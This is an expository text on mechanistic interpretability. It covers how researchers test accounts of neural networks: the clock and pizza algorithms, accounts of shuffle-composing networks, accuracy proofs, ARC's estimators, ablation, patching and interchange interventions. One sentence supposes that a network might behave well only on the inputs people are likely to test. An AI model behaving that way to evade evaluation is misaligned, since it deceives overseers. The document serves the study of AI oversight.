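$$\tfrac12(E_a + E_b) = \cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

Here E_a and E_b are the positions of a and b. The average points along half the angle of a + b (or in the opposite direction, if the first factor is negative), so the network only has to double that angle. It can do this without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons together make an absolute value. Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the pizza, since the average falls into one of a set of slices that each belong to an answer. Its scores differ from the clock's by one factor:

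$$\text{clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

So the pizza's score for the right answer should depend on how far apart a and b are, while the clock's should stay the same. With p = 7 and k = 1, the pairs 4 + 4, 0 + 1, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all have the answer 1. The clock gives that answer a score of 1 for every pair, while the pizza gives it 1, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22, respectively. The last score is lowest because 2 and 6 sit almost opposite each other on the circle, so their average is near the centre, where the slices meet.

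The two networks differed as predicted. To see the pattern clearly, Zhong and colleagues cut the embeddings of the fixed-attention network down to one circle at a time. The pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, and the clock formula about 75%. With one circle, the network's overall accuracy was 32.8%, and it got every pair wrong at certain values of a − b. With three circles, which are weak at different values of a − b, accuracy rose to 91.4%. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on a − b and was 100% with three circles.

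A second test compared the effects of nudging each embedding. If a network only adds E_a and E_b, nudging either one has the same effect on the scores. The clock multiplies them, so the effect of nudging E_a depends on where b is. On a scale where 100% means identical effects, the fixed-attention network scored 99.4% and the ordinary one 33.4%.

The clock formula explained three quarters of the variance in a network that doesn't use the clock, which is a good reason to be careful with figures like 95% until someone has tried a rival formula on the same network. The removal test would not have told the two methods apart either. The pizza formula's extra factor averages about 0.64 over all pairs, so keeping only the waves in a + b in a pizza network's scores would leave 0.64 times the clock formula, and the answers would still be right.

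Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the ordinary attention a network kept. Networks with little of it learned the pizza algorithm and those with a lot learned the clock, with a fairly sharp switch in between. Wider networks needed more attention to learn the clock. Some networks may use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. The main network of Nanda and colleagues could be one of these, because attention supplied the products for only two of its five frequencies.

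Many networks fit neither description. A strict test found circular embeddings in only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy, and in 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on networks' mechanisms, still describes the algorithm in such networks as trigonometric identities that implement modular addition. This is fair for the networks that people have analyzed in detail, but too general to apply to every network that learns the task.

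In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. In both, a neuron follows a wave of a single frequency, so it is active only when the answer belongs to a certain group of numbers. Groups from several frequencies together narrow the possibilities to one answer. Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of p. They counted the frequencies in clocks, pizzas and networks without attention, and logarithmic curves fitted the counts very well. But the abstract description can't predict which pairs a network will get wrong when someone cuts it down to one circle. For that, we still need to know whether the network is a clock or a pizza.

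### Three accounts of shuffling cards

The clock and the pizza turned up in different networks. In the next case, three teams studied the same kind of network and each gave a different account of it.

The network is given two shuffles of five cards, a and b, and has to identify the single shuffle, written ab, that has the same effect as doing b and then a. Five cards can be rearranged in 120 ways, and combining any two of these shuffles always gives another of the 120. The 120 shuffles form a group, meaning a set whose members combine in this way and can each be undone. The network has separate embeddings for the two inputs and one layer of ReLU neurons.

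*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for doing one shuffle after the other. To score a possible answer c, the network multiplies the matrices of a and b, multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c, and takes the trace, the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. For the 4 × 4 matrices that mattered most in the paper's main network, the trace is the number of cards that ab and c put in the same place, minus one. The right answer therefore scores 4 and every other answer scores less. Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w_k(a+b−c)).

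Chughtai and colleagues had evidence similar to the evidence for the clock. Two kinds of matrix explained 85% of the variance in the scores. Removing the product of the 4 × 4 matrices from the neurons' values raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55. But that product accounted for only 11% of the variance in the relevant neurons, and they did not fully explain how ReLU neurons would multiply 4 × 4 matrices.

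Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and could find no such multiplication, except for a trivial kind that tracks whether a shuffle is odd or even. They found neurons that check where single cards go. For one such neuron, suppose that b moves the card in place 5 to place j, and that a moves the card in place i to place 1. The neuron's input from b is 2j − 6 and its input from a is 6 − 2i, so they add up to

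$$(2j-6) + (6-2i) = 2(j-i)$$

This total is zero exactly when i = j, which means that ab takes the card in place 5 to place 1. Any other total is evidence against that. Knowing which of the 25 pairs of starting and final places hold is enough to identify the shuffle. The shuffles that take a given card to a given place form a coset, which explains the paper's title. Across 228 networks trained on shuffles of five or six cards, over 99% of neurons showed some pattern of this type.

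Both accounts give the same scores, because the number of cosets that ab and c share equals the number of cards that they put in the same place. The correlation between scores and traces, which had been evidence for the matrix account, supports the coset account equally well.

Stander and colleagues therefore turned to interventions, and the network reacted as they expected to each one. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has no cosets that a network could use, so the coset account cannot be true of those networks. The results were much the same:

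| Change to the network | Accuracy, five cards | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of a and b | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The last change also lowered the loss in both cases, although Stander and colleagues had cited that effect as one the matrix account did not predict. The coset account had passed tests it could have failed, but a network using a different algorithm passed them too.

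Wu and colleagues concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly and had missed how the neurons work together. In their account the matrices move a small set of vectors around among themselves, just as shuffles move cards. For the 4 × 4 matrices there are five vectors, and each pair of them, counting order, has its own neuron or neurons. For five cards the result comes down to something simple. Give each place j a height h_j, and let g be the shuffle a⁻¹cb⁻¹, where a⁻¹ and b⁻¹ undo a and b. If c is the right answer, g leaves every card where it is. Up to a constant and an overall scale, the score is

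$$\text{score}(c) = -\sum_{j=1}^{5} \max(0,\; h_{g(j)} - h_j)$$

Here g(j) is the place to which g moves the card in place j, so an answer loses points for every card that g moves up. The right answer moves no cards up, so it loses no points. If the heights are all different, any other answer moves at least one card up. The ReLU counts the upward moves and ignores the downward ones, whereas in the earlier account it had to multiply matrices in some unexplained way.

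This also explains something that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Networks can use two kinds of 4 × 4 matrix for five cards, but they learn one much more often. The common kind needs five vectors and so at least 25 neurons, while the rarer kind needs ten vectors and at least 100 neurons. Wu and colleagues already knew about this difference in frequency, so this is accommodation in Hitchcock and Sober's sense, but the neuron counts follow from the account without adjustment.

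Wu and colleagues distinguished the accounts by testing whether each was complete enough to guarantee a network's accuracy without running it on every pair. They trained 100 networks on five cards. The coset account guaranteed nothing for any of them. Their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, in about a third of the time it took to try every pair. The matrix account left the ReLU unexplained, so they could not use it to calculate the crucial step. They caution that a failed guarantee is not strong evidence against an account, since their way of turning the coset account into a calculation may have been too pessimistic.

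Their account also failed for 45 of the 100 networks, either because different neurons used different heights or because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. All 100 networks still showed both patterns that the earlier teams had reported.

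## If a network can simply be run, why predict it any other way?

The most accurate predictor of the digit network's answers is a copy of the network. It gives the same answer as the original on every image, mistakes included, and anyone can use it without knowing how it works. So a correct prediction shows understanding only if it has some advantage over running the network. It might take less work, come from a shorter description, or cover many inputs at once.

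Trying every input is out of the question for most networks. Even if every pixel were pure black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible digit images. The usual substitute is sampling, which means running the network on randomly chosen inputs and averaging the results. Suppose a network is right 99% of the time and someone tests it on 10,000 random inputs. The standard error, the typical size of the mistake in the measured accuracy, is

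$$\sqrt{\frac{0.99 \times 0.01}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.001$$

or 0.1 percentage point. The formula doesn't contain the size of the network, so sampling works as well for a trillion weights as for 23,860.

Sampling is much worse at finding rare events. If a network does something disastrous on one input in a million, the chance of seeing it at least once in 10,000 tries is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01$$

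Suppose a network produces a disastrous output on one input in a million, and a tester runs it on 10,000 random inputs. In 99 such tests out of 100, the tester sees no disasters and estimates the risk as zero. In the other test, the tester nearly always sees one disaster and estimates the risk as one in 10,000, which is a hundred times too high. The tester would need about three million inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing a disaster. Even then, the tester couldn't use the sample to estimate the risk on other kinds of input, where disasters may be common.

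### Proving that a network is accurate

Using an account of a network in a proof is one way to show that the account saves work. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network had one attention unit and no ReLU neurons, and their average accuracy over all 16.8 million possible sequences was 99.92%.

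The attention unit gives more weight to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and copies what it attends to. Given 40, 39, 12 and 5, it puts about 77% of its attention on 40 and nearly all the rest on 39, so 40 contributes the most to the output. Given 40 and three 39s, it still puts about 53% on the 40.

Each proof combines a general argument, valid for any network of this architecture, with a calculation on one network's weights. The calculation returns an accuracy that the network is certain to reach or exceed. Wherever the account leaves part of the network unexplained, Gross and colleagues assume that this part does as much harm as it possibly could. They measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation, and they tried 102 ways of constructing one. The main kinds compare as follows:

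| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check simplified sequences only | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the attention pattern | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right on certain simplified sequences, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the mixed sequences made from them. This makes the proof about four million times shorter, while lowering the accuracy it can guarantee by less than five percentage points. The third proof doesn't have to check every simplified sequence, because it uses the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size.

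The last two rows differ in how they combine worst cases. Suppose a proof requires the lowest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z). Finding the lowest f and the lowest g separately and adding them is quicker. The sum is never higher than the true lowest value, so it is safe to use, but it may be far too low, because the lowest f might occur at y = 3 and the lowest g at y = 50. If g hardly depends on z, most of g can be included in the search for the lowest f, so that both use the same y. This requires knowing that g hardly depends on z. Here that knowledge came from studying the mechanism, and using it doubled the guarantee.

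A network with a guarantee of 70% almost never fails when it is run. The guarantee is lower than the network's actual accuracy because of what the account leaves out. Among equally long proofs that relied on the description "larger numbers get more attention", the guarantees tended to be better for networks that fitted the description more closely. The size of the guarantee therefore partly measures faithfulness, though closeness of fit explained only about 41% of the variation for the kind of proof with the clearest trend. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for judging mechanistic explanations in general, with the tightness of the guarantee measuring accuracy and the length of the proof measuring simplicity.

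Small errors with no pattern limited the proofs. The attention pattern comes from multiplying four tables of weights. Replacing each table with a simple approximation leaves a small error in each, and in the real network these errors mostly don't accumulate. But Gross and colleagues had no short argument for why they don't, so the proof had to assume that the errors combine in the worst way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. The researchers suspect that often no short explanation exists. Such errors have more chances to compound in a network with more layers, so they are a serious obstacle to proving anything similar about a language model.

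### Estimating an average from the weights

Gross and colleagues suggest that it may help to replace the worst case with a reasoned guess about the typical case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their project, has built its research around this idea. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes a standard called the matching sampling principle. For any network M, there should be an estimator G that uses the weights and an explanation of their structure, takes no longer than running the network about 1/ε² times, and satisfies

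$$\left(G - \mathbb{E}[M(x)]\right)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}[M(x)]$$

Here 𝔼[M(x)] is the network's average output over random inputs and Var[M(x)] is the variance of that output. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from sampling 1/ε² inputs. For the network that is right 99% of the time, 10,000 runs correspond to ε = 0.01, and the inequality again allows an error of 0.1 percentage point.

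As written, the principle has a loophole, because the "explanation" could just state the average. ARC therefore requires the estimator to answer a question chosen at random from a large family, and limits the explanation to roughly the length of the weights, which is too short to list all the answers.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC admits it can't define precisely. The working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, and then a hundred test inputs all give 1. A sampler would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those hundred inputs as 1 but keep its estimate for the rest at 0 until it found a reason in the network's structure to change it. This makes sense if the network might behave well only on the inputs that people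 are likely to test, though it looks perverse for an ordinary network.

Knowing a network's structure helps most with rare events. In ARC's example, an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who knows they are independent can estimate this from about three million samples by measuring each condition separately, whereas waiting for a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ samples. But if the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

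ARC has met the standard for one family of networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain layered networks like the digit classifier. The networks had random, untrained weights, and their inputs were random noise. The task was to calculate each output's average over these inputs for one particular set of weights.

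Consider a single ReLU neuron whose total input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The neuron replaces the negative half with zeros, so its average output is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,z)] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.40\,\sigma$$

and nobody has to run anything to find it. A neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so its own input again roughly follows a bell curve, whose mean and spread one can work out from the weights. The trouble is the "roughly". Wu, Lecomte and colleagues also track how neurons vary together and how far their joint distribution departs from a bell curve. Statisticians call these quantities cumulants. Tracking more of them costs more and, in a wide enough network, gives a better answer.

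They prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the best version of the method needs fewer operations than sampling, by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof covers neurons that compute polynomials, and they tested ReLU networks by experiment. In networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers, the method's mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers it was 10 to 100 times smaller, and with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

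The results on rare events are more striking. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues changed the last step of four-layer networks so that each output was 1 if a total exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the average a probability p. When p is small, the typical error of an estimate from N samples, relative to p, is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p/N}}{p} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{pN}}$$

Always guessing zero has a relative error of 1, and sampling N times does worse than that once the probability p falls below 1/N. With enough computing power for 5,695 samples, that threshold is about one in 5,700. At probabilities a hundred times below the threshold, the cumulant method's relative error was still under 30%, and it remained more accurate than every rival method down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times below the threshold.

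Depth remains a weakness. In 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to estimate the average outputs of random networks by any method, within a fixed budget of operations. The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase, which closed to entries in October, the organisers chose networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep to give cumulant methods a better chance. *predicting a network without running*, an account by the contestant jamesrahenry, reports that two teams in the first phase found that multiplying a formula's answer by about 0.992 improved the result threefold, though nobody could derive the number.

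### From random weights to trained ones

A random network has no skill to explain, and its weights are independent of one another, so we can safely ignore most of the correlations that might arise among its neurons. Training destroys that independence. ARC acknowledges that doing well on trained networks is hard "even for tiny models". In 2025 it reported substantial but unfinished work on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the weights after that layer are trained. ARC does not expect cumulants to work even there, because the ones that take little compute to track may no longer be the ones that matter. In its 2026 overview, ARC says it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem in which the weights have structure.

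Trained language models with one to four layers provide some evidence. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC reported that methods using the models' internals estimated the probability of very rare outputs better than plain sampling did. But these were not ARC's later cumulant methods, and plain sampling is easy to beat on rare events.

The finished weights may also not be enough to explain how a network computes. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that no efficient algorithm can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, inspecting them would not reveal how the network works. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms, building its account of the computation from the history of one training run.

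For current language models, all of this is still a hope. *Returning to ARC*, an essay by ARC's executive director, points out that the only way to find out how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems is to run it and count. The essay puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete at about 10%. The riskier of ARC's two main bets, at less than even odds, is that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training the network to do it.

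### Giving the explanation to a reader

The explanations ARC has in mind could be as long as the network and no easier to read, since only an algorithm has to use them. They might predict very well and still fail de Regt's test of intelligibility. Another kind of experiment tests explanations written in ordinary language. A reader is given only a description of a neuron and some new text, and has to guess how strongly the neuron responds to each word.

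Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated this in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They gave GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron seemed to detect. GPT-4 then used only that description to predict the neuron's response to every word or word fragment in other passages, on a scale from 0 to 10. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real responses, so 1 means a perfect match in pattern and 0 means no relation. Just over 1,000 of the model's 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, got descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

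Even a high score can be misleading. A neuron that responds only to "Tuesday" might be given the description "days of the week". Bills and colleagues' main score used passages that strongly excited the neuron and passages picked at random. The first group would be full of Tuesdays, and the second would contain few days of any kind. The reader would guess nearly everything correctly, so the description would score well despite being wrong about the other six days. A low score is ambiguous too, since the description may be bad, the reader may be bad at using it, or the neuron may do nothing that a sentence can describe.

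In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) treated the descriptions as claims about exactly which inputs a neuron responds to. Even the highest-scoring descriptions had high error rates. Huang and colleagues also altered the neurons' values to test whether the neurons affected the model's behaviour as the descriptions suggested, and found little or no evidence that they did.

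Later protocols use easier questions and cover many more objects. By mid-2024, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers could extract features, which are properties of the input that a network represents in its internal activity, from models with billions of weights. Guessing a number for every word takes a lot of compute when there are millions of features to score. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) instead had a language model read a feature's description and pick out the passages that activate the feature. In a variant called fuzzing, the model sees passages with some words highlighted and judges whether those words are the ones that activate the feature.

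The difficulty of these tests depends on the wrong answers they include. The description "days of the week" still passes if the other passages are about cooking, but fails if some of them mention Friday. A capable reader may also do well by guessing, so the score should be compared with the same reader's score when given no description, or one written for another feature. Paulo and colleagues also test a feature's effects by strengthening it inside the model and measuring how well its description fits the change in what the model writes.

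## How does altering a network's insides test an account of it?

Engineers understand every part of the MOS 6502, a microprocessor that ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, so it is a good test for methods normally used on systems people don't understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience techniques to a simulation of the chip's 3,510 transistors.

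One of these techniques is the lesion study, in which researchers look at what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

| Games that no longer started | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | about 1,565 |

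The chip's transistors make up simple devices such as adders, which any program can use, so none is specialised for Donkey Kong. A game fails to start if it happens to need an operation that the missing transistor helps with. Someone who got these results from a brain might wrongly report 186 parts that each specialise in one game. The experiment correctly showed that some transistors were necessary for only one game, but this reveals little about what those transistors do, and Jonas and Kording doubt that the pattern would carry over to other games. They think the lesions would have been more informative if they could have controlled exactly which code the chip was running, or if they had known that it contained adders and had looked for them.

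### What to put in place of the missing part

Jonas and Kording "removed" a transistor by holding it permanently on. Holding it off instead might have stopped different games. Anyone who ablates part of a network must also choose a value to replace that part's output, because the next layer still takes a number from it as input.

Mean ablation sets a neuron to its average value. Suppose a neuron's value always lies between 9 and 11, with an average of 10, and only the variation within that range carries information. Setting the neuron to 10 deletes that information and leaves everything else in place. Setting it to 0 also deletes the information, but it gives later layers a value they never normally receive. If the network then fails, we can't tell which change caused the failure.

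In patching, the experimenter runs the network on a second input, records the value of the chosen part, and then reruns the first input with the recorded value in place of the original. The network computes everything after that point as usual. If the two inputs differ only in one respect, such as a name, any change in the output shows that the part carried information about that difference.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used these methods in *Interpretability in the Wild* to study how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task they call indirect object identification. The model gives the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. The scores differ by 3.56 on average, and a gap that size makes the right name about e³·⁵⁶ ≈ 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

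Wang and colleagues were looking for a circuit, a set of connected parts that carries out one task. They considered the model's 144 attention units, called heads. To find the heads that affect the output directly, they used a narrow form of patching that changes what a head sends along some routes and leaves its other routes alone. They took the replacement values from the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that it no longer had a right answer. Only a few heads near the end of the model made much difference. The researchers then looked for the heads that influenced those heads, and worked backwards towards the input.

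In the resulting account, some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others use this information to steer the attention of a third group, the "name movers", away from "John". The name movers then copy "Mary", the name they still attend to, into the output. Wang and colleagues checked the copying separately by calculating what a name mover would output if it attended to only one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

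The circuit contains 26 heads, each of which matters only at certain words, so it makes up 1.1% of all combinations of a head and a word position. Two kinds of head in the circuit complicate any test by removal. Some make the right answer less likely, so removing them improves the score. Others, the backup name movers, copy names only when someone removes the regular name movers. An experimenter who removed only the regular ones would underestimate their contribution, because the removal also changes what other heads do.

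The account also doesn't explain what the model's ordinary neurons do, though the model needs them for the task. In most layers, removing all of that layer's neurons did little harm, but removing the neurons from all layers after the first at once left the model unable to do the task.

### How much of the behaviour does a circuit recover?

To score a circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the gap between the right and the wrong name is left. If M is the whole model and F is the model with only the circuit working normally, the score is

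$$\frac{F_{\text{right}} - F_{\text{wrong}}}{M_{\text{right}} - M_{\text{wrong}}} \times 100$$

If the gap falls from 3.56 to 2.67, for example, the circuit scores 75%. Researchers call this score faithfulness, but it measures only behavioural faithfulness. A worse description can also score higher, because leaving out the heads that push against the right answer may raise the score above 100%.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that such scores depend heavily on seemingly unimportant details of the ablation. An experimenter has to choose, among other things, the replacement value, the word positions to alter, and whether to damage a normal run or repair a spoiled one. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made all the same choices.

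Wang and colleagues defined the GPT-2 circuit by the connections between heads, but tested it by removing whole heads. Suppose the account includes head A only because A sends something to head B. The test leaves A intact, so A can also send information to every other head in the circuit through connections that aren't in the account. A stricter test would cut those connections too.

Even the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation method. Replacing activations with their average over sentences with other names preserves what those sentences have in common, including the fact that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. With zero ablation, it would have to determine much more and might fail with the same heads. Miller and colleagues conclude that a score reflects both the circuit and the researcher's method. A claim that a circuit "explains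 75% of the behaviour" therefore means little without a description of what replaced the activations outside the circuit.

### Swapping one variable

Removing a head can show that the network needs it, but not that it carries the information the account assigns to it. To test that, we can change the information and predict the network's new answer. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a theory of such tests in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). They treat the network and the account as systems whose variables we can alter. The account is correct, at its own level of detail, if altering any of its variables always gives the same output as altering the matching part of the network.

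The standard alteration is an interchange intervention, which uses two inputs called the base and the source. The experimenter runs the network on the base, but sets one part to the value it would have had on the source.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, tried this on Alpaca, a language model with seven billion weights. They instructed it to answer yes only if an item's price lay between a lower and an upper amount. One possible account has a true-or-false variable for each comparison:

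$$L = [\text{lower} < \text{price}], \qquad U = [\text{price} < \text{upper}], \qquad \text{answer} = L \text{ and } U$$

Take a base where the price is too low and a source where it is too high:

| | Range | Price | L | U | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.00 to 7.00 | 1.00 | false | true | No |
| Source | 2.00 to 6.00 | 9.00 | true | false | No |
| Base, with L from the source | | | true | true | **Yes** |

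The right answer to both questions is No, but the account predicts that the network will answer Yes after the swap. A Yes would be surprising unless the altered part carried L. If that part carried the finished answer, for instance, the swap would replace one No with another, and the network would still answer No.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the account predicts:

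$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps with the predicted output}}{\text{all swaps tried}}$$

The hard part is finding L in the network. At each layer, Alpaca holds 4,096 numbers for each word, and L need not be any single one of them. It might be a combination, such as the sum of two numbers. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, write the swap as

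$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^\top Q)\, r_{\text{base}} + Q^\top Q\, r_{\text{source}}$$

In the formula, r is the list of numbers, and Q picks out the combinations of them, called a subspace, that are supposed to carry the variable. The formula takes those combinations from the source and everything else from the base. Suppose each list has only two numbers, (1, 4) for the base and (5, 2) for the source, and their sum carries the variable. The swap gives (2, 5), which has the source's sum, 7, and the base's difference (second minus first), 3.

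Wu, Geiger and colleagues let gradient descent find the subspace. The search adjusted 16.8 million numbers to make Alpaca's answers after swaps agree with the account's. They compared the account with three others that would also answer every question correctly:

| Variables in the account | Best IIA | IIA with random subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| Lower comparison only | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Both comparisons | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
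| The range, as a single item | 0.72 | about 0.60 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |

Alpaca itself answered 85% of the questions correctly, and the accounts don't model its mistakes, so 0.86 is about as high as one could expect. The account with only the lower comparison also passed the test and scored even higher, but that doesn't make it better, because it doesn't specify how Alpaca handles the upper price.

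A search with 16.8 million adjustable numbers could easily overfit, so the results on new questions are more convincing. A subspace found with the range 5.49 to 8.49 worked just as well with the range 2.51 to 5.51, where IIA was 0.95. With instructions to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no", the score for both comparisons was still 0.83. A low score would have been harder to interpret, because the search might have missed the variable, or Alpaca might have stored it in a form that no subspace captures.

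### Tracing one prompt at a time

Interchange interventions require an account to test. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in 2025 by Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, describes a way to generate accounts. Researchers trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made of features that are easier to label, then traced which features contributed to which others on one prompt. They called the resulting diagram an attribution graph.

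For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas, then to "Austin". Since the graph describes the substitute, the researchers checked it by intervening on the original model. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is effectively an interchange intervention, and it gives good evidence that the model works out the state as a step towards the answer. But the method gave the researchers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples don't represent the model's behaviour as a whole.

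### Passing the test for the wrong reason

A swap can change the answer exactly as predicted even though the network never uses the altered subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed how in 2023. Imagine a network that outputs its input x and has three hidden neurons:

$$a = x, \qquad b = 0, \qquad c = x, \qquad \text{output} = c + 2b$$

The network's output normally depends only on c, because a has no effect on it and b is always 0. Suppose someone proposes that the sum a + b carries x, and tests this with a base of 1 and a source of 5. The base has a = 1 and b = 0. The swap has to raise the sum from 1 to 5 while keeping the difference a − b at 1, so it sets a to 3 and b to 2. The output, c + 2b, becomes 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, as the proposal predicts. The same happens for every pair of inputs, so IIA is 100%.

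The swap used a, which encodes x but doesn't affect the output, to switch on b, which can affect the output but normally never does. We can test for this by swapping each component separately. Swapping a alone leaves the output at 1, and so does swapping b alone, since b is 0 in both runs. Swapping c alone changes the output to 5. If an effect disappears when we leave out the part of the subspace that doesn't affect later layers, the subspace was not carrying the information in normal use.

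Other false results come from testing many possibilities without correcting for the number of tests. In 2009 a team of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, without that correction, found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. If someone tests 50,000 places, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about 50 will look meaningful by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on networks has the same problem, because many of its methods, including some based on interventions, give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

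A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite the first network's internal values as a sum of a few features chosen from a very large set. Researchers then describe each feature in words and score the descriptions. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that common scores are often too similar to distinguish a trained model from one with random weights. The text going into a random network still has structure, and that may be enough to produce a feature that responds to one particular word. A high average score is therefore not evidence that a trained model's features are products of training, though they may be.

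The control is to run the whole procedure on a network with random weights. Wu, Geiger and colleagues did this with an untrained model of Alpaca's design, which couldn't do the price task at all. Their search still found subspaces with an IIA of up to 69%, about the same as always guessing the most common answer. The search could even find a subspace that switched the output between "dog" and "give". But in tests with new ranges and new instructions, the random network's score fell to 0%, while Alpaca's stayed above 80%.

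New data can also reveal a less obvious error. Biderman and colleagues describe a study of BERT, an older language model, in which single neurons and directions (combinations of neurons) seemed to represent simple concepts, partly because the researchers were looking at a narrow range of text. For example, a direction that responds to sentences about ships in news articles might really represent trade. Researchers can check for this with a distribution shift, which here means testing the direction on text in which ships and trade don't go together.

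### Are neurons the right parts?

All these tests depend on how we divide the network. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. For example, a well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If so, it would be a mistake to label each neuron with a single concept.

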